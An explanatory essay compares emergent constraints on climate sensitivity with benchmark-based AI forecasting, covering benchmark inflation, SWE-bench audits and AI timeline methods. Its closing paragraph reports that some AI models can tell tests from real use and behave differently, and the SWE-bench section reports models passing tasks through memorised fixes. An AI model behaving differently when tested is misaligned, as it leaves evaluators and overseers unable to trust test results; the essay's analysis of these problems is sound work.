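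Grise's team found a link between subtropical clouds and ECS in both generations, and the link is plausible. These clouds thin out in many models as CO2 rises, and losing a bright cloud lets in more extra sunlight than losing a dim one. The Southern Ocean probably predicted ECS because tuning made it a proxy for the subtropics, and it stopped doing so when fewer models had the same fault.

Caldwell and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could instead have made a good constraint disappear by matching it. If all developers had made their models satisfy a constraint found in CMIP3, the predictor would no longer have varied across CMIP5 models, and the correlation would have vanished too. They find this hard to imagine for any of the 19 constraints they studied, and the publication dates support their view. Four of the five constraints they could test on both generations were published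 between 2008 and 2012, which left modelling groups little time to build them into CMIP5 models.

Hourdin and colleagues are more concerned about the future. If modelling centres agreed on one set of targets, their simulations would become more alike. They write that this "would not reduce the uncertainty but only hide it". In the invented example, developers could bring every predictor value close to 1.3 with adjustments that don't change ECS. The predictor would then match the observation in every model, but the ECS values would be as spread out as before and still centred on 3.2 K.

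### Two ways to match the past century

Observed warming is a natural tuning target for modellers, and it also seemed to hold up best as a predictor from CMIP5 to CMIP6. In the poll by Hourdin and colleagues, 35% of modellers rated 20th-century warming as very important or decisive when developing a model, and 30% said they would not consider it at all. Some want to keep the temperature record as an independent check, while others think it is too valuable not to use.

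A model can match past warming for the wrong reason. While the heating F is still growing, the warming is roughly F / (λ + γ), where λ is the heat lost to space per degree of warming and γ is the heat lost to the deep ocean per degree. F is uncertain because of the cooling from pollution particles. As an example, two invented models both have a γ of 0.8, and doubled CO2 adds 3.6 watts per square metre in each.

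| Model | λ | Heating so far (watts per square metre) | Warming so far | Transient climate response | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate cooling from pollution | 1.2 | 1.70 | 0.85 K | 1.8 K | 3.0 K |
| Strong cooling from pollution | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.85 K | 2.3 K | 4.5 K |

These models simulate similar past warming, but they will diverge as greenhouse gases come to dominate. In 2007 Kiehl found this pattern in real models, and those with higher climate sensitivity had less total heating. Hourdin and colleagues say this could mean that some developers tuned to past warming, deliberately or not, although there are other explanations and the pattern was less clear in CMIP5.

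Tests at the American laboratory GFDL showed how such tuning could work. The laboratory's CM3 model warmed too little over the 20th century because pollution particles made its clouds too reflective. Researchers later got more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support. GFDL did not adopt this setting in CM3, which was already finished. A group that adopted such a setting would improve its model's predictor value while making its clouds less realistic.

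Constraints from observed warming capture every feedback at once, but the case for them is weaker if developers tune models to the same record, because part of the agreement between models and observations then comes from the tuning. The effect may be limited, since these constraints usually rely on the warming of recent decades, and tuning to the whole century only partly determines that trend.

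### Practice for the test

The clearest measurement of the effect in language models comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which covers models from 2024 and earlier. The paper examines what happens when developers use their knowledge of a benchmark during training, for example by adding exam-style questions to the training text or choosing the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. These practices differ from training on the benchmark's own questions, which most researchers regard as cheating.

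Researchers compared 56 base models trained before or after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models further on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from this training, probably because the newer ones had already had plenty of similar practice.

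To test this explanation, the researchers compared older models before and after training them on the practice material. The training raised their scores by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the real gap between generations. The researchers also rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Newer models outperformed older ones only on the rewritten versions, so they had probably learned to handle the format rather than memorized the questions.

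The practice also made the models' scores easier to predict from training compute. The R² of the fit rose from 0.943 to 0.989 on MMLU and from 0.901 to 0.958 on GSM8K. The fitted curve already allowed for the average gap between newer and older models, so the improvement came from removing differences within each group. Unequal practice had been adding scatter, as the inflated values do in the invented example.

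Such gains affect forecasts. The GSM8K formula by Ruan and colleagues predicts a score of 60% for the largest Llama 2. If practice with multiple-choice questions raised the model's MMLU score by 7 points and changed nothing else, the formula would predict 68%, although the model would be no better at maths.

A model that has worked through 600,000 maths problems may have learned some maths, and a forecaster who wants to predict performance on similar problems should count that gain. The gain misleads only to the extent that it doesn't carry over to the target. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results show that practice can account for the gap on the benchmark, but not how much of the gain would carry over to harder work.

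### A coding benchmark and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model's solution to each problem has to pass tests that the model does not see. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI published its audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the original fix solved three issues and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

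Because of these faults, the highest achievable score is well below 100%. If 82 of the 500 problems are impossible to solve from their descriptions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model. A forecaster who assumed a maximum of 100% would have attributed the slow progress to limits of the models.

Some models also solved tasks despite the faults, but for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning cited release notes for the feature that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

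OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. It did not say how many points this adds, and it has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use. But its criticism has some independent support. Epoch AI, which reports its own runs on 484 of the problems, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

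If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the other tasks can contribute at most 70%. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the answer in training. Faulty tasks make models look more alike than they are, because failing good solutions lowers the scores of strong models and passing bad ones raises the scores of weak models.

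### Looking for inflation elsewhere

Inflation may not be equally serious everywhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* looked for it in AIME 2025, a school maths competition whose problems became public in February 2025. Models released before then could not have trained on them. The researchers used scores on MATH-500, an older set of maths problems, to predict AIME scores on the logit scale, and added a term for models released after the competition:

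logit(AIME) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after the competition, otherwise 0)

If later models trained on the problems, γ should be positive. Across 90 models, it was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

The researchers find no clear evidence of inflation in this result but say that modest contamination remains possible. The test can't rule out much more contamination either, because the 95% range (p = 0.15) runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimated shift. It also estimates only a shift common to all later models, γ. If only some developers had trained on the problems, the clearest sign would be wider scatter among the later models, which γ does not measure. And since every model in the test came out after MATH-500, scores on MATH-500 may be inflated too.

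The same study also measured how quickly open models approach a ceiling, by estimating the score that only the best 2% of tuned models with 13 billion parameters exceed. Between the earliest and latest models in its data, which run to March 2026, this score rose from 3% to 94% on a competition maths benchmark, but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro. Larger models now have only six points left to differ by on the maths benchmark, so it is much less useful than MMLU-Pro for comparing them. A forecaster who uses both as predictors should expect the fitted weights to change even if no developer has inflated its scores.

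For a forecaster, the most useful measurement would be the correlation between a benchmark and some other capability before and after developers began training for the benchmark. Studies that measure this directly are hard to find. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared scores with compute, and the AIME test was for a change in score level. One difficulty is that a researcher would need about 90 independent models from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correlation from 0.78 to 0.55, and most collections contain fewer once related models count as one. Developers also don't announce when they start training for a benchmark, and the other capability would have to be one they hadn't trained for.

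### Keeping a predictor useful

Evaluators can keep the questions secret, as OpenAI does for GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach OpenAI describes as costly but increasingly necessary. Secrecy prevents models from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train them on similar tasks, which was enough to produce the 19-point gap on GSM8K. Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish the best score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have a standard error of 3.6 points, as on HumanEval, the highest score will be about 5.5 points too high on average.

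A new benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but SWE-bench Pro lost much of that room within eight months. Changing the predictor also means refitting the line with fewer models. An index that links benchmarks through the models they share, as Epoch AI's does, avoids starting over, but it can carry over inflation from the old benchmark. A model with an inflated score on the old benchmark will seem more capable than it is, so its uninflated score on the new benchmark will make that benchmark look too hard.

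Another approach is to give every model the same practice before testing it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. This takes little compute compared with the original training, and it made scores more predictable. But evaluators can do it only with models whose parameters they can adjust, which excludes most of the leading commercial models.

Averaging many benchmarks helps when their faults are unrelated. Kearns argues that many flawed measurements together can still give a good estimate of an ability. In the invented example, inflation with a standard deviation of 0.3 cut the slope from 2 to 1. Averaging nine predictors with independent inflation of that size would raise the slope to 1.8, but only to 1.3 if the inflation had a correlation of 0.5 between predictors. Benchmarks in the same format are likely to have correlated inflation, since practice with multiple-choice questions,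 for example, raises scores on all multiple-choice benchmarks.

The remaining option is a predictor that developers have no reason to optimize, such as an obscure benchmark or an exam that did not exist when they trained the model. It stays useful only while few people rely on it. Climate scientists can choose not to tune a quantity, and Hourdin and colleagues discuss tuning only individual processes and using the global energy balance and other large-scale measures to check the finished model. They doubt that this is practical yet, because small errors in the energy balance cause large errors in temperature.

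They ask modelling groups to publish what they tuned to, so that researchers can see which models were tuned to the predictor. They also suggest releasing two or more versions of a model that differ only in tuning. AI developers could similarly publish a model's scores on a benchmark and on a harder task, both before and after training it for the benchmark. Forecasters could then measure how much of the gain carried over to the harder task.

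## How official assessments and forecasts weigh these relationships

Publishing a single range for ECS requires deciding how much weight to give relationships that may partly result from chance, tuning or shared simplifications. Two groups of climate scientists made this decision in 2020 and 2021. Both were cautious, but they trusted different constraints.

### The 2020 review

The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, launched its assessment after a workshop in 2015. Steven Sherwood, who had proposed the mixing constraint, led a team of 25 that also included James Annan, Julia Hargreaves and Mark Zelinka. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, estimated S, the value of ECS that the 150-year short cut gives. They used three lines of evidence:

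- Process evidence is what theory, observations and detailed models imply about the strength of each feedback.
- Historical evidence is the warming since the 19th century, compared with estimates of the heating that caused it.
- Evidence from past climates comes mainly from the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, and from warm periods millions of years ago.

They combined the three with Bayes' rule:

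P(S | all evidence) ∝ prior × L(process) × L(historical) × L(past climates)

Each L is a likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the sensitivity were S. The full calculation uses priors on six feedbacks rather than on S itself. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the errors in the three lines of evidence are independent.

The process evidence gave a total feedback λ of −1.30 ± 0.44 watts per square metre per degree. If doubled CO2 adds about 4 watts per square metre (F), the formula ECS = −F/λ gives 2.3 K for a λ of −1.74 and 4.7 K for a λ of −0.86, close to the published 66% range of 2.3–4.6 K. The range extends further upwards because sensitivity rises faster as λ approaches zero. Historical warming is good evidence against a low S but does little to rule out a high one, since climate models show that 20th-century warming could have been fairly weak even if sensitivity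 is high. The cold of the Last Glacial Maximum is the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 K. Together, the three lines of evidence gave a 66% range of 2.6–3.9 K.

Sherwood and colleagues avoided taking feedback values directly from climate models unless they could check the mechanism against other evidence. They used the models mainly to work out what observations to expect for a given climate sensitivity.

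### Seventeen constraints with a wide error bar

The team also collected 17 emergent constraints based on today's climate and recalculated them with the same regression, using CMIP3 and CMIP5 models. The best estimates of S ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 K. The team then repeated the regressions with λ as the target, because features of today's clouds or humidity are more closely related to feedbacks than to the heating from CO2. The average estimate of λ was −1.01, and leaving out the constraints that had failed Caldwell and colleagues' checks changed it by at most 0.05.

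The 17 estimates of λ had a standard deviation of only 0.14, but Sherwood and colleagues gave the group an uncertainty of ±0.6. They reasoned that researchers may have chosen their predictors, consciously or not, to strengthen the correlation. A constraint also assumes that the models are unbiased in everything else that affects λ, and most of the proposed mechanisms remain unverified.

A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. With a heating of 4 watts per square metre, the team's main result is close to a bell curve for λ of −1.28 ± 0.27. Combining this with an independent estimate means averaging the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the constraints' estimate has an uncertainty of ±0.6, it gets a sixth of the weight.

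| Uncertainty in λ from the constraints | 66% range for S |
|---|---|
| Constraints left out | 2.6–3.9 K |
| ±0.6, the team's choice | 2.7–4.0 K |
| ±0.3 | 3.0–4.1 K |
| ±0.14, the spread between constraints | 3.4–4.2 K |

The second row matches the team's full calculation. The last row would be right only if the constraints shared no errors, but most of them depend on related features of low clouds in the same models.

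Even with the wide error bar, the team left the constraints out of its main result for three reasons. Many of the constraints had not held up in other sets of models or lacked a known mechanism. It was unclear how far they overlapped with the process evidence, which uses some of the same cloud observations. The team had also chosen the ±0.6 by judgement. It added the constraints only as a test, treating them as independent to see the largest effect they could have.

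The table compares that test with others.

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.6–3.9 K | 2.3–4.7 K |
| Emergent constraints added | 2.7–4.0 K | 2.4–4.8 K |
| Process evidence removed | 2.4–4.1 K | 2.0–5.2 K |
| Historical evidence removed | 2.3–3.7 K | 2.0–4.6 K |
| All past climates removed | 2.6–4.6 K | 2.2–6.4 K |
| Every value of S equally likely beforehand | 2.8–4.5 K | 2.4–5.7 K |
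| More room for surprises in the evidence | 2.5–4.0 K | 2.2–4.9 K |

Removing a line of evidence also checks for dependence. Climate models help to interpret all three lines, so one error in the models could distort more than one of them. If two lines overlap, leaving one out removes the double counting, but it also discards that line's independent information. Sherwood and colleagues therefore think these tests give generous upper limits on the effect of dependence between any two lines. An error common to all three could have a larger effect than the tests show.

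### The IPCC's choice

*AR6 WGI Chapter 07* (2021), the climate sensitivity chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, treats emergent constraints as a separate, fourth line of evidence. It divides the published constraints into two classes. One uses changes in global or near-global temperature, or in the planet's energy budget. The other uses particular processes, such as low clouds, or errors in the simulated present climate.

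They based their estimate on the temperature and energy class alone, whose seven studies have best estimates of 2.4 to 3.3°C. They set aside the cloud constraints, most of which give 3.5 to 4°C, because a constraint on low clouds does not limit errors in other feedbacks. For example, models may lack a cooling effect from the spreading tops of tropical storm clouds, which would make the real ECS lower than the cloud constraints imply. Models may also exaggerate the cooling that occurs when ice in clouds turns to liquid, which would make the real ECS higher. The cloud constraints served only as support for the finding that low clouds amplify warming.

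They also set aside Ψ, the measure of temperature variability, even though it uses global temperature. Its median estimate had ranged from 2.5 to 3.5°C depending on method and data, and it rose from 2.8°C with CMIP5 models to 3.7°C with CMIP6 models. Heat uptake by the deep ocean also makes the estimate's upper limit less certain.

The seven remaining studies use only five kinds of observation: temperatures at the Last Glacial Maximum, temperatures in the Pliocene (a warm period about three million years ago), warming since the 1970s, cooling after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, and satellite measurements of the energy budget. If five such constraints were independent and each gave 2.7 ± 0.8°C, they would combine to a 90% range of about 2.1–3.3°C. The IPCC considered some of the constraints nearly independent but declined to combine them this way, because many of the studies reuse the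 same climate models and the method may have undiscovered biases. It assigned the group a 90% range of 1.5–5.0°C, with "medium confidence".

Their stated reason for the upper limit, that no study in either class had a 90% range extending above 5°C, slightly overstates the evidence. The satellite study in their table reports only a 66% range, 2.4–4.5°C, around a median of 3.3°C. If the upper half of its distribution follows a bell curve, its 90% range would extend to about 5.4°C.

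| Line of evidence | Best estimate | Likely (66%) | Very likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Warming since the 19th century | 2.5–3.5°C | above 2.2°C | above 1.8°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | below 4.5°C | above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | not given | 1.5–5.0°C |
| Combined | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C |

The IPCC combined the lines of evidence by expert judgement rather than by formula, and rounded to the nearest half degree. The 2.0°C lower limit comes from the process evidence and the warming record. The 5.0°C upper limit matches the emergent constraints, the only line of evidence with an upper 90% limit that low. Citing the 2020 review, the IPCC added that combining the other lines statistically also gives a limit close to 5°C. The two "likely" limits lie about halfway between the best estimate and the 90%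 limits. The IPCC had only medium confidence in the top of the 90% range.

The cited calculation is a useful check but not an outside one, because Piers Forster, who helped lead the chapter, and three of its lead authors were also on Sherwood's team.

The constraints carried more weight for the transient climate response, the warming by the time CO2 has doubled. The IPCC combined several constraints from recent warming into a 90% range of 1.1–2.3°C, with "high confidence". It gave them and the warming record slightly more weight than the process evidence. That weighting fits CMIP6, where recent warming predicted the transient response about as well as in CMIP5.

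### Where the two assessments part ways

The two assessments used the term "emergent constraints" for almost opposite evidence. None of the 17 constraints in the 2020 test is among the IPCC's seven. The 17 are mostly about clouds, humidity and rainfall, and they raise the estimate of S. The seven are based on temperature and energy, and they point to values at or below 3.3°C. Sherwood's team discussed constraints from past climates and recent warming separately, in its chapters on past climates and the historical record.

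Separating the classes this way protects the IPCC's estimate from a bias in the models' clouds, but the temperature constraints have biases of their own. The IPCC judged it more likely than not that natural variability had made the estimates from warming since the 1970s too low. If so, it dropped a group that may be biased in an unknown direction and kept some studies that are probably biased low. The best estimates of 2.4–3.3°C don't allow for this, though the wide range of 1.5–5.0°C does.

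The two also differ in how they treat dependence between lines of evidence. The 2020 team left emergent constraints out of its main result, so any overlap between them and the other lines could affect only a side test. The IPCC included them and widened their range to compensate. Some overlap remains in its final estimate, because the warming record counts both as historical evidence and in the constraints from recent warming, and the Last Glacial Maximum also counts twice. The IPCC acknowledged this but argued that the combined range should still lie closer to the narrowest of the individual ranges.

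### Too much weight, or too little?

Sanderson and colleagues think researchers tend to give emergent constraints too much weight. They point out that published ranges for key climate quantities have been stated confidently but are inconsistent with one another. They want every constraint to be weighed alongside other lines of evidence that could reveal an error common to all the models. Neither assessment relied on a single constraint, so this criticism applies more to the original studies than to the assessments.

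It has more force at the top of the IPCC's range. *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* (2024) calls constraints from past climates the IPCC's strongest evidence against a high ECS. It warns that feedbacks may change with the state of the climate, so the response to an ice age or to a much warmer world may not match the response to doubled CO2 today. The IPCC had considered this problem and was reassured by the similar results for the cold Last Glacial Maximum and the warm Pliocene. That is reasonable, although both results depend on climate models to estimate how feedbacks change between such climates.

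The argument for giving emergent constraints more weight is that a wide error bar can waste good information. In the 2020 test, halving the uncertainty of the constraints from ±0.6 to ±0.3 would have raised the lower end of the 66% range to 3.0 K. Someone who trusts the cloud mechanisms could reasonably argue for the smaller uncertainty. But Schlund and colleagues reported in the same year that most cloud constraints performed weakly in CMIP6, which makes that argument harder to defend.

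Researchers have kept looking for better constraints, partly because the models still disagree. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) notes that the assessed ranges have narrowed while the models' values have not converged, and proposes an alternative to single emergent constraints. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, base their constraint on the share of ice in clouds, the property behind many of the high ECS values in CMIP6. Any new constraint of this kind may also overlap with the process evidence, which already includes high-latitude clouds.

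### Three anchors for one forecast

AI forecasters now combine relationships of this kind too. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tries to date the arrival of an "automated coder". This is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for code. In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the group estimated the capability required in three ways:

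- Time horizon. The forecasters extend METR's time horizon to the length they think an automated coder would have. They don't know what that length is, or whether any finite length is enough.
- Coding uplift. This is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The forecasters extend it to the level that an automated coder would provide.
- Revenue. They fit a curve from Epoch AI's capability index, the single score pooled from many benchmarks, to the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. They then guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have.

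They named uplift and revenue as possible alternatives to METR's trend in the discussion under their *Q1 2026 timelines update*, before they worked out the results, so they are less likely to have chosen these methods because of the results they gave.

The forecasters give uplift the most weight. In the simplest version, they assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

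The result depends heavily on today's uplift, and measurements of it vary widely. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because of who chose to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives about 33 months starting from 1.2 and about 13 months starting from 4.

Support for the doubling time is also weak. It comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so the change of measure may explain part of the rise. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

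A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments. A speed-up, however large, doesn't show that the AI can work without people. If one essential step still needs a human, a company cannot dismiss all its programmers.

### What the revenue curve adds

Revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index:

revenue ≈ current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The forecasters prefer predicting revenue from AI capabilities to extrapolating its trend over time because capability-based forecasts respond to changes in the pace of AI progress. If capability growth slowed, predicted revenue growth would slow too.

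The data provide little evidence that capability drives revenue. They follow one leading developer at a time, so they form a single history in which both rose. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, and the group puts current capability growth at 15 points a year. Those two trends alone give a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 points, whether or not capability drives revenue. To test whether it does, a forecaster would need data on several developers whose index scores rose at different speeds.

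The forecasters know that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. They expect growth to slow, and estimate that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. With a gain of 15 points a year, that means revenue grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points. If an automated coder corresponded to a hundred times today's revenue, it would be 30 points away on the original curve and up to 43 points away on the adjusted one, a difference of about ten months. Climate scientists make similar adjustments when they widen or shift a constraint by judgement.

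### When three methods agree

The three methods gave similar arrival dates, which the forecasters found surprising and "somewhat encouraging". Kokotajlo wrote that the methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, and became slightly more confident as a result.

The three methods are not fully independent. Each estimates how much capability is needed, and the group then uses the same model of future AI progress to convert that into a date. If the index rose by 10 points a year instead of 15, all three dates would move about 50% further away. The forecasters also used the index to correct the uplift doubling time, because Anthropic's newest model in the surveys was above the company's long-term trend. The same few people chose the uncertain values for all three methods. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not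 to look at the results while choosing. One of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values.

Suppose each method's date has an error of about two years. If the errors are independent, two of the dates will typically differ by 2.8 years, and the average of all three will have an error of 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, two of the dates will typically differ by only 1.3 years, but the average will have an error of 1.9 years. Methods that share most of their errors should therefore agree closely, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

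The group's calculation is more careful than Kokotajlo's comment. It combines the methods as a weighted mixture:

P(date) = w₁P₁(date) + w₂P₂(date) + w₃P₃(date)

where the weights add up to 1. A mixture does not become narrower when its parts agree, so it doesn't count shared evidence twice. Sherwood's team multiplied its likelihoods, which does narrow the result, and so it had to examine the dependence between them. The AI group's mixture avoids that problem but gives up any gain from evidence that really is independent.

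The other two forecasters were more cautious than the model. Brendan Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and put his own figure at 60%. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, as he had with an earlier version, whose dates he now thinks were too early. These adjustments serve the same purpose as the ±0.6 in the 2020 review, though nobody knows whether they are the right size. All the group's dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments or companies.

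### Benchmarks in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest AI counterpart to an IPCC assessment. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated its advisory panel, but its independent expert writers controlled the content. Its range of possible futures is much wider than the AI Futures Project's. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate.

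The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives inflated scores and unrealistic test conditions as possible causes of the evaluation gap that the report's experts describe. Both problems can affect many tests at once, so forecasters who use several benchmarks to predict real performance cannot assume that the errors will cancel.

Another difficulty is that some AI models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This has no climate equivalent, because clouds behave the same way whether or not a satellite is measuring them. If a model behaves differently in tests, running more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference, and a forecaster would need observations from real use to correct for it.
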